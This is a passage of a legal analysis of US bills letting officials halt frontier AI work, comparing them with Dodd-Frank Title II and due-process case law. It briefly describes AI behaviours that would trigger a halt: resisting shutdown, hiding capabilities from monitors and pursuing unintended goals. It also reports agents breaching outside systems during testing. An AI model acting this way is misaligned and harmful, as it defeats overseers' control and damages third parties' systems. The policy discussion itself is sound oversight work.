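If the Secretary lets a provisional order end without issuing a final one, no court can decide whether the evidence supported the provisional order. A provisional order that lasted 19 days, as the June halt did, could end before the hearing decision was due, leaving the developer without any ruling on whether the halt was justified. A Secretary with a weak case therefore has a reason to issue only a provisional order.

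The bill tries to prevent a series of short halts by forbidding the Secretary to issue a second provisional order against substantially the same activity unless the facts are materially different. But the Secretary decides whether they are, and the bar on early court review also applies to the second order. Two provisional orders in a row could stop a developer's work for up to 90 days without a judge considering the evidence. Letting courts immediately review only whether the facts had materially changed would close this gap without delaying the first halt.

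### The AI Kill Switch Act

Representative Ted Lieu's competing bill, the *AI Kill Switch Act* (H.R. 9917, 2026), would let the Secretary of Homeland Security issue an order only after determining that a "covered incident" has already occurred. This makes the bill narrower than press accounts such as Law360's *Proposed AI Bill Lets DHS Hit 'Kill Switch' On Risky Systems* suggest.

One kind of covered incident is unintended conduct by an AI system that kills at least 10 people or causes at least $100 million in economic damage. The other kinds require no deaths or economic damage. They are interfering with a lawful instruction to shut the system down, concealing a capability or action from a monitoring mechanism, and a "loss-of-control scenario," which includes any case in which the system pursues a goal that its developer or operator did not intend. Since AI systems often misunderstand what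 people want, a Secretary could read that last term very broadly.

The trigger excludes red-teaming, in which testers deliberately try to make a system misbehave, and other structured testing. The Secretary therefore could not use this power if a laboratory test showed that a model could help someone build a biological weapon. The FRONTIER Act would let the Commerce Secretary act on the same result before anyone misused the model.

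The testing exception could also cause trouble when a test goes wrong. *September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reported that AI companies disclosed that month that their agents had breached outside systems, including government websites, during testing. A company might claim that such a breach happened in structured testing and was therefore exempt. The government could reply that the bill's definition of red-teaming requires a controlled environment, and that a model that has entered someone else's network is no longer in one. The government's argument is stronger, but the question is open because the bill does not define "other structured testing".

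The Kill Switch bill covers companies that make a system available to third parties and earned at least $500 million from that technology in the previous calendar year. The system's development must have used computing power worth more than $100 million. A model used only internally by its developer appears to fall outside the bill, even if it is more capable than anything on sale. The Secretary could order a company to stop running a system, cut off users, suspend particular accounts or shut the system down, and the response must be "proportionate to the nature and immediacy" of the incident. Unlike section 8, the bill does not expressly mention stopping a training run.

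The company has 48 hours to ask the Secretary to reconsider, and the order stays in force meanwhile. The Secretary has five days to answer, and silence counts as a refusal. The company can also petition the D.C. Circuit within 60 days of the order. The bill does not require it to seek reconsideration first, so it could apparently go to court on the day the order arrived, much earlier than under the FRONTIER Act.

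The bill sets no deadline or standard of review for the D.C. Circuit, which would probably apply arbitrary-and-capricious review, the usual test for agency decisions. A larger problem is that the judges might have too little evidence to review. An appeals court normally works from the agency's written record and does not hear witnesses. The bill requires the Secretary to report the determination to Congress, but not to give the company a written explanation or access to the evidence. It does require the company to preserve the model's weights (the numbers that determine how it behaves) and its operating data, which would help a court or an independent expert reconstruct what happened.

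The bill also sets no end date for an order. The FRONTIER Act requires the Secretary to make a new finding every 90 days, but a Kill Switch order could continue until the Secretary chose to lift it. A company that missed the 60-day limit might have no later chance to contest the order, even if it had since fixed the problem. Violating an order could cost up to $20 million a day.

As soon as practicable after receiving the order, the company must tell each user and operator about it, and how it might affect them, to the extent it can. For a system with millions of users, this would make it practically impossible to keep the order secret.

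### How the bills compare with Title II

| | Title II | FRONTIER Act, section 8 | AI Kill Switch Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | Seven findings, including that the company is in default or in danger of it | Imminent catastrophic risk; a preliminary determination is enough for a provisional order | A covered incident that has already occurred |
| Timing of court review | Before the seizure, unless the board consents | After a final order, up to 45 days into the halt, except for some constitutional claims | After the order, apparently from the first day |
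| Deadline | Court must rule within 24 hours | Court must set a schedule within 10 days of filing; no deadline for a ruling | Company must file within 60 days; no deadline for a ruling |
| Standard of review | Arbitrary and capricious, for two findings only | Arbitrary, capricious or otherwise unlawful, for the whole order | None stated |
| Secrecy | Sealed petition and a criminal disclosure ban | No disclosure ban; final orders are public, with redactions | Company must notify users |
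| Default if time runs out | Court's silence grants the petition | Provisional order ends by day 45 if the Secretary has not decided the hearing | Secretary's silence counts as refusing reconsideration |

Neither bill copies Title II's court procedure. Both let an official act first, and neither tries to keep the halt secret. Letting an official act first makes sense if speed is the main concern, since even a 24-hour wait could be too long when a model is already causing damage. But neither bill requires a second body to agree, so a single cabinet officer could halt a company's work before anyone outside the executive branch had looked at the evidence.

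The two bills would also conflict if Congress passed both as written. The FRONTIER Act provides that no other law authorizes a halt for imminent catastrophic risk unless that law expressly refers to section 8, and the Kill Switch bill doesn't. A company that received a Kill Switch order could argue that the order was really about a future catastrophe and was therefore unenforceable. Homeland Security would answer that it was responding to a past incident. In an emergency, this dispute could take up time the court needed for the evidence. Congress would prevent it by adding one sentence to either bill.

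### Where the bills stand

Sponsors introduced both bills on 23 July 2026, according to the official record of H.R. 9917 and the Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte's *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026). In early September the FRONTIER Act was pending in the House Energy and Commerce Committee with three Republican and three Democratic sponsors, according to LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026). Kelley reported in *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act* (2026) that one of the sponsors, Suhas Subramanyam, wanted the committee to vote on amendments that month and to add language on containing AI models. His request followed an incident, also cited by the Kill Switch bill's sponsors, in which OpenAI's models hacked the AI company Hugging Face without anyone intending it.

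Saxena (2026) reports in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* that no AI bill had reached the House floor by 17 September. Senate Republicans blocked attempts that month to fast-track two AI safety bills, according to Lau and colleagues.

On 19 November Trahan released a revised outline of the FRONTIER Act and promised the full text later, according to Targeted News Service. That text does not appear to have been published yet, and it is unclear whether the revision changes the halt powers. Anyone drafting from section 8 should first check the new version, particularly the 45-day limit and the bar on early court review. Any bill not enacted before the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027 will have to be reintroduced.

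Public reaction to the FRONTIER Act has mostly concerned other parts of it. In a release from the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, Daniel Parshall of the Canary Institute for AI Policy commented on the bill as a whole, praising seven weeks of revision that left it with "gaps closed, clocks tightened, and new teeth added." The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation was more critical. Its *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes* objects that the bill would override state safeguards and gives whistleblowers no way to report violations. The second objection is partly relevant to halts, because a developer's employees may be the first to know that a model is dangerous, and the Secretary would need their evidence to justify an order.

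## Whether the court should rule before or after the halt begins

Title II requires the government to go to a judge before it seizes a company, while both AI bills let an official halt the work before a court reviews the decision. The Constitution allows either sequence but sets conditions on acting before court review. A halt statute that did not meet those conditions would likely be challenged in court the first time an official used it.

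### The due-process argument

The guarantee of due process binds the federal government through the Fifth Amendment, and states and cities through the Fourteenth. A developer contesting a halt would argue roughly as follows:

1. A halt deprives the developer of property, such as income from its contracts and the use of its own models and computers.
2. The government must normally give notice and a hearing before it deprives anyone of property.
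3. In an emergency it may act first, provided it has good grounds.
4. It must then offer a prompt hearing at which the owner has a real chance of reversing the decision.
5. A halt without a prior hearing is therefore unconstitutional unless there was an emergency and a prompt, meaningful hearing follows.

The government would probably accept most of this. Merrill counts money, securities and even a paid job under an unexpired contract as property, so a developer that already sells access to a model should have no trouble with the first step. A developer stopped from training a new model might, because a court could see its future profits as only a hope. The two sides would mostly argue about what counts as an emergency, and how soon and how thorough the later hearing must be.

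### What the Supreme Court has accepted in emergencies

On 2 October 1906, Chicago health inspectors told a cold-storage company to hand over 47 barrels of poultry that they considered rotten. A city ordinance let them destroy such food without a hearing. The company refused, so the inspectors stopped its entire business until it complied. The company sued, arguing that there was no emergency because the poultry would keep for three months in storage, which left time for a hearing.

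The company lost at the U.S. Supreme Court in *North American Cold Storage Company v. City of Chicago* (1908). The justices thought that someone would have to guard the barrels until the hearing, and that even a guard might not keep them off the market. They largely let the legislature decide whether such food justified acting before a hearing. But the inspectors' opinion did not settle whether the poultry was rotten. The owner could sue afterward, and the officials would then have to prove to a jury that the food had been unfit to eat.

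This case is the best precedent for a government that wants to halt AI before a court rules, because it gives legislatures wide freedom to decide what counts as an emergency. But the justices also remarked that closing the company's whole business seemed "arbitrary and wholly indefensible," although the company had chosen not to press that point. An order covering one dangerous model would be easier to defend than one that shut down everything its developer does.

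Officials may seize property before a hearing even when the danger is not physical. Between September and December 1948, federal officials seized Nutrilite, a food supplement, eleven times. Nobody claimed that it was harmful, but the officials objected to its sales booklet, which in a 1947 version had credited the product with curing or greatly helping ailments from hay fever to deafness. The distributor wanted a hearing before officials could order multiple seizures. In *Ewing v. Mytinger & Casselberry, Inc.* (1950), a majority of the U.S. Supreme Court refused, holding that when only property is involved, the owner need only get a hearing and a judicial decision "at some stage."

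That phrase alone would let the government postpone a hearing almost indefinitely, but every Nutrilite seizure came with a court case in which the distributor could defend its booklet. The majority did not approve a period in which no court could hear the owner, so *Ewing* gives only limited support to a law that keeps a halted developer out of court for weeks. Justice Robert Jackson's dissent also cited the trial court's finding that officials had brought many cases to harass the company and damage its business before any could be tried, and officials could abuse a halt in the same way.

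The words "only property" also matter because a developer might argue that releasing a model is speech, and the Supreme Court has been much stricter about restraints on speech. In *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), the Court required a film censor to go to court promptly and to bear the burden of proof. Courts have not settled whether releasing an AI model counts as speech, but if it does, the government would need to go to a judge quickly.

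Banking cases are weaker support for an AI halt, although they seem to be the closest parallel to Title II. On 20 May 1946, federal regulators put a conservator in charge of the Long Beach Federal Savings and Loan Association without notice or a hearing. They alleged, among other things, that a director had unlawfully removed a $50,000 cashier's check while examiners were at work. In *Mallonee v. Fahey* (1946), the U.S. District Court held that the governing law itself should have provided for notice and a hearing, and it returned the association to its managers.

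In *Fahey v. Mallonee* (1947), the U.S. Supreme Court reversed that decision. Jackson, writing for the Court this time, called the seizure a "drastic procedure" but accepted it because a bank's credit cannot survive an investigation and because regulators had long used it. He also held that the association could not challenge the conditions of the law under which it was chartered. An administrative hearing had been available after the seizure, but the association's shareholders had obtained an injunction to stop the hearing.

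Merrill argues that this reasoning does not carry over to the companies covered by Title II, since most of them have no such charter and the government does not insure their customers' money. The objection is even stronger for AI developers, which also lack a tradition of sudden government takeovers. Congress could require developers to hold a license and accept halts as one of its conditions. But as Merrill notes, justices rejected a similar argument in a 1974 case about a dismissed federal employee, so a drafter should not depend on this one.

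### How soon the later hearing must come

The most useful case on timing is the U.S. Supreme Court's *Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation v. Mallen* (1988). A grand jury indicted the president of an Iowa bank for making false statements to the FDIC and to his own bank. The FDIC suspended him without a hearing. Four days after he received the order, he asked for a hearing, and the agency scheduled it for 19 days later. The law gave the agency up to 30 days to hold the hearing and another 60 to decide.

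The justices unanimously upheld the procedure, including the possible 90-day wait. They considered how much the delay would hurt the banker, why the government needed the time, and how likely the suspension was to be a mistake. They also pointed out that a rushed decision could hurt the banker, because an agency in doubt would probably leave the suspension in place.

A drafter should not assume that 90 days would be allowed in every case, because the justices relied heavily on the indictment. It meant that an independent body had already found probable cause to believe that the banker had committed a crime. The indictment had also already damaged his reputation, so the suspension did little further harm to it. An AI halt might have no independent finding behind it, and the halt itself could persuade customers that a model is dangerous. A developer would therefore have a good argument for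 a faster hearing. Alternatively, a statute could require an outside auditor or a second agency to confirm the danger before the halt begins.

In *Mallen*, the justices also distinguished *Barry v. Barchi* (1979), in which New York had suspended a horse trainer for 15 days after one of his horses failed a drug test. The state could suspend him before holding a hearing, but it had to hold one "without appreciable delay" afterward. Its procedure was unconstitutional because he could easily have served the entire suspension before the state had to prove anything.

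These cases suggest that the FRONTIER Act's bar on early court review is not unconstitutional merely because the first hearing is before the Secretary, since the hearings in *Mallen* and *Fahey* were also before agencies. The bill is more vulnerable if a provisional order can end before the Secretary has to rule on it, because the developer would then be in much the same position as the horse trainer. Requiring a decision on every contested order, even one that had already ended, would still not give the developer a prompt ruling. Setting an earlier deadline for the hearing or allowing court review sooner would be safer.

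### Weighing a prior hearing against the danger of delay

Courts now usually decide how much procedure due process requires with a three-part balancing test from Powell's opinion in *Mathews v. Eldridge* (1976). Eldridge had received federal disability benefits since 1968. In 1972 a state agency concluded from medical reports and his answers to a questionnaire that he had recovered. He could respond in writing before his benefits stopped but could not have a full hearing until afterward. If he won, he would receive the missed payments. He argued that the hearing should come first.

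The Supreme Court ruled against him. It had required a prior hearing for people losing welfare payments in *Goldberg v. Kelly* (1970), but disability benefits did not depend on financial need. Powell wrote that courts should consider:

- the private interest at stake;
- the risk that the existing procedure will lead to a mistake, and how much an additional safeguard would reduce that risk;
- the government's interest, including the cost and burden of the additional safeguard.

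A halted developer has a large private interest at stake, although it keeps its property and can resume work if it wins. The risk of a mistake is also large, because officials would be relying on disputed test results and forecasts. Both points seem to favor a hearing before the halt, but only to the extent that the hearing would prevent mistakes. If checking a test result takes two weeks, a hearing held tomorrow would not prevent many, and one held three weeks into the halt could be far more accurate.

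The government's interest varies the most. If a model is already attacking computer networks, any delay could allow more damage. If a developer plans to release a model tomorrow, the government might have time to call a judge but not to hold a contested hearing. If a training run has six weeks left and the danger arises only after release, the government could probably hold an ordinary hearing first. A statute that always allowed officials to skip prior notice would therefore be harder to defend than the FRONTIER Act, which requires notice first unless the danger is too close to allow it.

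As Merrill argues, courts applying this balance should compare the value of one more safeguard with the burden it would impose, rather than the company's whole interest with the public's. In a financial crisis, the public's interest would outweigh any company's, but the company might well deserve another 24 hours to prepare. Merrill doubts that a court could measure the extra danger from another day of delay. Courts would have the same difficulty with AI, though the calculation at the end of this section shows which numbers they would need.

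### Later review of bank seizures and pesticide bans

Two federal systems already let the government act first and defend itself in court later. Under *12 U.S.C. § 191*, the Comptroller of the Currency, who supervises national banks, can appoint a receiver for one without prior notice or a hearing. The bank then has 30 days to sue in its home district or in Washington, and the court must decide "upon the merits" whether to remove the receiver. Congress added this right to sue to § 191 only in 2006, although similar provisions already covered other seizures.

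Banks seldom use these rights, Merrill explains, because by the time a court could rule, another bank would usually have taken over the deposits and many of the assets, and those transfers would be very hard to undo. A lawsuit would also publicize the regulators' low opinion of the bank and frighten away depositors. Even a bank that was solvent when the government seized it would probably be insolvent by the time it won.

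Merrill reads these laws as allowing a judge to decide the facts and the law afresh, but courts have not always agreed. After regulators seized Franklin Savings Association in Kansas in 1990, a federal judge held a full trial and ordered them to give it back. The appeals court reversed in 1991, holding that the judge should have reviewed the agency's record under the deferential arbitrary-and-capricious standard. A drafter who wants a full later trial should therefore say so in the statute.

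Pesticide law is a closer model for an AI halt because it stops a product but leaves the manufacturer in business. A company generally cannot sell a pesticide in the United States unless the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) has registered it. Canceling a registration can take a long time, so section 6(c) of the Federal Insecticide, Fungicide, and Rodenticide Act lets the agency suspend it in the meantime to prevent an "imminent hazard."

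Normally the EPA must notify the manufacturer before suspending a product. The manufacturer has five days to request a hearing, which must begin within five days of the request unless both sides agree to wait. After the evidence closes, the hearing officer has ten days to make a recommendation and the agency has seven more to decide. In an emergency, the EPA can suspend the product immediately and hold this hearing afterward. The manufacturer can then go straight to a federal district court, even while the agency's hearing continues. The suspension remains in force unless the judge stays it for being arbitrary or procedurally improper.

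This arrangement answers the main objection to the FRONTIER Act's timing. The EPA can stop a dangerous product before a judge rules, and the manufacturer can go to court without waiting 45 days. Giving AI developers the same right would not delay a halt. It would only require the government to have a record it can defend in court when it acts.

The EPA used this emergency power in August 2024 for the first time in almost 40 years. It suspended DCPA, a weedkiller used on crops such as broccoli and onions, after concluding that exposure during pregnancy could alter a fetus's thyroid hormone levels and harm its brain development. AMVAC, the only manufacturer, soon agreed to give up its registrations, and the EPA canceled them that October. As a result, no court ruled on whether the emergency was real.

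The DCPA suspension was also slow for an emergency action. The EPA demanded a thyroid study in 2013, received it in 2022, and had two years to analyze it, whereas officials halting an AI model might have only a few days of test results. The emergency suspension of another weedkiller, 2,4,5-T, is a useful example of a contested case. Dow Chemical challenged it in court in 1979. About six weeks after the EPA acted, a federal judge in Michigan refused to stay the suspension. That was quick for a scientific dispute but far longer than the one day Title II allows.

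### What prior approval achieved in Ireland

Ireland's Credit Institutions (Stabilisation) Act 2010 let the finance minister direct a failing bank to take steps such as issuing new shares to the state, but only after obtaining an order from the High Court. The minister could apply without the bank present, and the court could sit in private. The judge had to grant the order if the minister had followed the required procedure and held a reasonable opinion that was free of legal error. The bank and its shareholders then had a few working days to ask the court to set the order aside.

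The Irish judges worked quickly. The Act became law on 21 December 2010, and two days later the High Court made an order that let the state put €3.7 billion into Allied Irish Banks. In July 2011 shareholders of another group, Irish Life & Permanent, voted against a state investment that would give the government almost complete ownership. The High Court ordered the investment six days after the vote.

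Challenges took far longer. Shareholders of Irish Life & Permanent asked the High Court to set its order aside. In November 2016, more than five years after the High Court made the order, the European Union's Court of Justice ruled that EU company law had not prevented it. By then the state had sold the group's life-insurance business to a Canadian company.

Ireland's experience shows that judges can approve an urgent intervention within days, even without an automatic-approval rule. It is much weaker evidence that they would catch a mistake. When a judge hears only the minister's side, in private and under a deferential test, a quick approval may mean that the evidence was strong or that nobody was there to question it. The Irish government also faced long litigation afterward despite getting prior approval, but the same can happen when a government acts without it. Litigation over the 1946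 Long Beach seizure, which had no prior court approval, was still reaching the U.S. Supreme Court in *Mallonee v. Fahey* (1954).

### Merrill's case for later review, and the reply

In *Dodd-Frank orderly liquidation authority*, Merrill (2014) argues for full court review after the seizure, as the House bill provided. The receiver could deal with the most urgent contracts immediately. The government would then notify everyone affected, and any of them could sue.

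The main advantage of ruling after the halt begins is that the court could follow its normal procedures. As Merrill points out, once the seizure is public, there is no need for a sealed hearing, a one-day deadline or a ban on telling creditors.

But if nobody can undo a seizure, court review is worth more beforehand, when a judge can still prevent it. Merrill himself concedes that courts would hesitate to reverse a receivership, and that nobody can put a liquidated company back together. Scott (2012), in *Dodd-Frank*, argues that by the time a company won an appeal under the existing Title II, it would already have suffered irreparable damage, and it might have no way to claim compensation from the government.

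The reply assumes that the prior hearing can stop a bad seizure, which Scott also doubts. He expects that a judge facing a huge file and a one-day deadline might approve the petition because so much paperwork looks reasoned, or let the deadline pass without ruling. Still, even a rushed judge could probably catch a crude abuse, such as an attempt to seize a company that is not a financial company, though later review is better at catching complicated mistakes.

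For a liquidation, the best arrangement would be a short court check before it begins and a full hearing before the receiver makes the most important sales. Congress could have required both in Title II. Its mistake was to use a rushed prior hearing as a substitute for a full later one.

### A halt can end, but a lost lead may not return

Merrill's proposal suits AI halts better than the bank seizures he designed it for, because a court can lift a halt. A developer can save a partly trained model and resume training later, though it will have paid for idle computers and staff in the meantime. Withdrawing a product does more lasting damage, because customers may move to a competitor and stay.

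A developer's lead over its competitors is the hardest thing to restore after a halt. Suppose a developer is 90 days ahead of its nearest rival, and the government halts its work for 45 days while the rival continues at the same pace. The halt cuts the lead in half. If a judge rules that the halt was unjustified, the developer can go back to work, but the judge cannot give it back the 45 days. After a bank seizure, the government could at least argue that money with interest would repair most of the losses, but it would be much harder to put a price on a lost lead.

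But waiting can also cause permanent harm. If a developer publishes a model's weights, people around the world can copy them within hours, and no court order can retrieve every copy. If the government had to win a hearing first, the weights might be published before the court ruled. A halt of a few days would give the judge time to decide while either outcome was still possible.

The sequence should therefore depend on which mistake would be harder to repair. If the harm could happen before a judge can rule, the government should be able to impose a short halt first, and the developer should be able to challenge it in court from the first day. If the danger is weeks away, the government should have to go to court first. It should also need a judge's approval before ordering anything permanent, such as deleting a model's weights. Deletion would destroy the developer's property and possibly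 the best evidence that the order was wrong. The Chicago storage company made the same complaint about its poultry in 1908, but model weights are much easier to store securely than poultry.

### When waiting for a judge costs more than halting

A hypothetical example can show how imminent the danger must be to justify halting the work before a court rules. Suppose a halt would cost $100 million a day and a judge could rule tomorrow. The government can halt the work now or let it continue until the ruling. The judge rules tomorrow either way, so the two choices differ only in what happens before then.

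Halting now costs $100 million for certain. The expected harm from waiting a day is the chance that the harm happens that day, *p*, multiplied by the size of the harm, *H*. If *C* is the daily cost of the halt, waiting is worse when *p* × *H* is greater than *C*, which means *p* is greater than *C* ÷ *H*.

| Size of the harm | Daily chance above which waiting is worse | The same daily chance over 30 days |
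|---|---|---|
| $1 billion | 10% | 96% |
| $10 billion | 1% | 26% |
| $100 billion | 0.1% | 3% |

The $1 billion row matters because the FRONTIER Act treats a risk as catastrophic at that amount of property damage. For a harm that large, the government should act before a judge rules only if the harm is almost certain to occur within a month, which in practice might mean that an attack is already under way. For a $100 billion harm, a much smaller chance is enough to justify acting first.

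The example also shows why imminence matters. Suppose officials think that a model has a 5% chance of causing $100 billion in harm over the next year, spread evenly across the year. The expected cost is $5 billion. But the chance on any one day is only about 0.014%, so a day's wait has an expected cost of about $14 million, far less than the $100 million cost of a day's halt. The government may have a strong case for stopping the model, but it can wait for a judge to rule first.

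The calculation is simplified in ways that could change the answer. It counts only money, not deaths or the damage to public trust if the government halts a company to punish it. It treats every day of a halt as equally expensive, although the first day may cost little and by the fortieth the developer may have lost its lead. It also assumes that a halt would prevent all the harm. If a halt removed only half the danger, the daily chance of harm would have to be twice as high to justify it.

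The timing of review may affect the judge's decision. A judge who would have refused to approve a halt beforehand might hesitate to lift one that officials say is preventing a disaster. Officials may also bring fewer weak cases if they must persuade a judge first. Both effects favor prior review.

The most serious problem is that nobody can measure the daily chance of harm with much confidence, and the official who wants the halt would be the one to estimate it. For a $100 billion harm, an official who put the chance at 0.2% a day would halt before the court ruled, while one who put it at 0.05% would wait. Tests of the model might not show which estimate was right. A statute could at least require the official to include the estimate and the reasons for it in the order, so a court could examine them later.

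## What the court may examine, and how closely

Title II limits both which of the official's findings the judge may examine and how closely the judge may examine them. The judge can review only the findings that the company is a financial company and that it is in default or in danger of default, and can reject them only if they are arbitrary and capricious.

### Why a Title II judge reviews only two findings

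The court may not review the Secretary's other five findings, which include those on harm to the wider financial system, private alternatives and the effects on creditors. Even if a company in danger of default proved that its collapse would hurt no other firm, the judge would still have to approve the seizure.

The law's sponsors do not appear to have explained this limit, but it has plausible defenses. Judges often decide whether a company can pay its debts, but they have no special skill at predicting whether its failure would spread to other companies. Officials who answer to an elected President arguably should make that prediction. The 24-hour deadline also leaves little time for a wider inquiry.

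Scott doubts that even the default finding is simple enough for a one-day review. A company large enough for Title II would probably hold hundreds of billions of dollars in assets, many of them rarely traded, so there might be no market price to value them by. He points to the January 2008 collateral dispute between AIG and the investment bank Goldman Sachs, which showed how much such valuations depend on judgment. He also complains that the appeals courts, which have more time, must work from the same one-sided record.

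Merrill objects that officials have very broad discretion to put a company through Title II rather than ordinary bankruptcy. He thinks this may violate the Constitution's requirement that bankruptcy laws be uniform. That objection would not apply to an AI halt, where the vagueness of the excluded findings matters more. Skinner (2025), in *Financial Stability and Bank Agency Discretion*, argues that terms such as "financial stability" have let banking regulators go beyond their express mandates and avoid scrutiny by Congress. The FRONTIER Act defines a catastrophic risk more precisely, but officials would still have to judge whether a risk was "material."

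In a lawsuit challenging Title II, a group of states called its limits on review "draconian," according to Bracewell. A federal appeals court held in 2015 that the states could not sue because they had not shown that the law harmed them, so it never ruled on the limits.

Congress allowed broader review in an earlier financial emergency. The October 2008 law behind the bank bailouts let courts set aside the Treasury Secretary's actions if they were arbitrary, capricious, an abuse of discretion or contrary to law (U.S. Code, section 5229). The law restricted injunctions, but courts could still review most of the Secretary's reasoning. An emergency can justify limiting what a judge may order in the first few days without permanently limiting what the judge may examine.

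### How arbitrary-and-capricious review works

The leading explanation of the test comes from a case about car safety. In 1977 the federal government ordered carmakers to install airbags or automatic seatbelts, which protect people who do not buckle up. It estimated that these devices could prevent about 12,000 deaths a year. By 1981 manufacturers planned to put automatic belts in about 99 percent of new cars, most of which owners could easily detach and leave detached. The government decided that the rule might save few lives for its cost of about $1 billion, and withdrew it.

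The Supreme Court ruled that the government had not justified the withdrawal. All nine justices agreed that if detachable belts were the problem, officials should have considered requiring airbags. Justice Byron White's opinion in *Motor Vehicle Mfrs. Ass'n of U.S., Inc. v. State Farm* (1983) describes how a judge should review such a decision:

1. The judge checks that the official examined the relevant evidence.
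2. The judge looks for an explanation that rationally connects the facts to the decision.
3. The judge looks for serious mistakes. The official may have relied on something Congress did not want considered, ignored an important part of the problem, contradicted the evidence, or reached a conclusion too implausible to attribute to expertise or a difference of opinion.
4. The judge considers only the reasons the official gave. The judge cannot supply a better one, but can forgive unclear writing if the reasoning is still possible to follow.

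Justice Brett Kavanaugh stated the test more briefly in *Seven County Infrastructure Coalition v. Eagle County* (2025), asking whether the action was "reasonable and reasonably explained." An appeals court had blocked an 88-mile railway in Utah because the government's 3,600-page environmental report did not fully analyze the oil drilling and refining that the railway might encourage. The Supreme Court reversed, and Kavanaugh warned judges not to micromanage officials' choices about how much detail to include. He also wrote that a flaw in such a report does not always justify canceling the project. Much of the opinion concerns environmental law, but the government would probably cite it in a halt case to argue that a gap in the Secretary's analysis should not end the halt.

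This kind of review can be fast because the judge normally reads the agency's file instead of hearing new witnesses. In *Guaranty Savings Loan Association v. Federal Home Loan Bank Board*, regulators decided on 5 December 1985 to put an Arkansas savings association into receivership. The trial judge dismissed the association's challenge 12 days later, ruling that it had failed to prove from the agency's file that the decision was arbitrary.

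### Questions of law after Loper Bright

Officials also have to interpret the statute that gives them their power. For 40 years, under the doctrine from *Chevron* (1984), courts accepted an agency's reading of an ambiguous law if it was reasonable, even if the judge would have read it differently. The Supreme Court ended that practice in *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024). Judges must now decide for themselves what a statute means, though they still defer to agencies on facts and policy.

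If the FRONTIER Act became law, a judge would therefore decide what "imminent" means without deferring to the Secretary of Commerce, but would defer to the Secretary on whether the facts showed an imminent risk. This division would help developers because the bill's definition of an imminent catastrophic risk is loose enough to tempt an official to stretch it.

It is less clear whether *Loper Bright* applies to a statute that sets its own standard of review, as Title II does. The decision rests on the Administrative Procedure Act, which requires courts to decide "all relevant questions of law." Section 5382 mentions only whether the Secretary's determination is arbitrary and capricious. In March 2026 the Supreme Court decided *Urias-Orellana v. Bondi*, an asylum case under an immigration statute that requires deference. It held that courts must defer both to the agency's findings of fact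 and to its decision that those facts did not amount to persecution (The Regulatory Review, *Expanded Deference, Diminished Review, Relief Restricted*, 2026). In a footnote, the Court treated *Loper Bright* as inapplicable where a statute itself requires deferential review, according to the Americans for Prosperity Foundation's *Supreme Court Declines To Address Lurking Loper Bright Question* (2026).

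If a statute on AI halts copied Title II's wording, the government could cite this case to defend a halt, arguing that the judge must defer when the Secretary applies a term such as "covered developer" to a particular company. The company would answer that applying a definition is different from deciding what it means, and that a decision based on a misreading of the law is arbitrary in any case. The company's argument seems stronger on pure questions of meaning, but Congress could avoid the dispute by stating that the court decides all questions of law independently.

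### What the judge found wrong in MetLife

The government can lose even under deferential review. The best evidence is a case it lost in the district court in Washington that would hear Title II petitions. The case arose under Title I of Dodd-Frank, which lets the Financial Stability Oversight Council, a group of regulators, place a large financial company under stricter supervision if the company's financial distress could threaten the country's financial stability. As in Title II, the court may ask only whether the decision was arbitrary and capricious.

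The council told the insurer MetLife in July 2013 that it was under consideration. Over the next year or so, officials met the company 12 times and received more than 21,000 pages from it. In December 2014 the council voted 9–1 to designate MetLife for the stricter supervision. Judge Rosemary Collyer's opinion in *MetLife, Inc. v. Financial Stability Oversight Council* (2016) canceled the designation for three reasons:

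- The council's published guidance had promised to assess how vulnerable a company was to financial distress. The council did not do this for MetLife, and it denied that it had changed its policy.
- The guidance also defined a threat to financial stability as one severe enough to cause significant damage to the economy. The council added up what other firms had at stake in MetLife, such as $30.6 billion in one type of security, but never estimated how much they would lose or how those losses would damage the economy.
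- The council refused to consider what the designation would cost MetLife, although the company argued that the cost could make it more vulnerable to distress.

On the second point, Collyer wrote that "a summary of exposures and assets is not a prediction." An official who justified halting an AI model by listing its dangerous capabilities, without explaining how they would lead to a catastrophe, could lose for the same reason.

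The government did win on whether MetLife counted as a financial company. MetLife argued that its foreign business, which held more than 30 percent of its assets, did not count toward the 85 percent threshold. Collyer read the statute herself and disagreed. Under Title II she could have reviewed that question and perhaps some of the first problem, because vulnerability to distress is close to danger of default. She could not have reviewed the damage to the economy or the cost to the company. The two-of-seven limit would therefore have kept the court from reviewing much of the reasoning that failed in this case.

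The case is much weaker evidence that a judge could catch such mistakes in a day. MetLife sued on 13 January 2015, and Collyer heard arguments on 10 February 2016, according to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, which supported the company. She ruled on 30 March, more than 14 months after MetLife sued and seven weeks after the hearing. The government appealed but settled in January 2018 under a new administration, according to the encyclopedia entry *MetLife Inc. v. Financial Stability Oversight Council*. No higher court decided whether she was right, and her ruling on costs is especially open to challenge because Title I does not expressly require the council to consider costs.

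The ruling could also give officials an incentive not to publish their methods. The council lost partly because it departed from methods it had published. Under the FRONTIER Act, a Secretary of Commerce who published no methods for technical assessments would avoid both this kind of challenge and the assessments themselves. Congress could remove the incentive by setting a deadline for publishing the methods.

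### Which findings a court could review in an AI halt

If Congress copied Title II's pattern, a judge could check whether a company was a covered developer and whether one finding about risk was reasoned, but not whether a narrower order would have worked. The FRONTIER Act opens the whole order to review, but a drafter could also treat each finding separately.

Coverage is the easiest finding to review. A judge could compare the developer's computing records with the statutory threshold in a few hours and stop an order against a company that Congress never meant to include. The parties could still dispute some points, such as whether computing used to generate training data counts. There is little reason to exclude this finding from review, but reviewing it protects developers only slightly, since a company can be covered without having built anything dangerous.

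The evidence of danger is the most important thing for the court to examine, and a review that left it out would be close to useless. An official who must defend the evidence in court has a reason to check it first. However, a judge may misunderstand a technical test and lift a justified halt. Some of the evidence may also be secret, which makes it harder for the developer to correct the government's mistakes. These are good reasons for some deference in the first few days, but not for putting the evidence beyond review.

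The court should review imminence separately because officials could easily treat a dangerous model as one that is about to cause harm. Judges are poorly placed to forecast harm themselves, but they can require the Secretary to state what is expected to happen, roughly when, and why an ordinary hearing would come too late.

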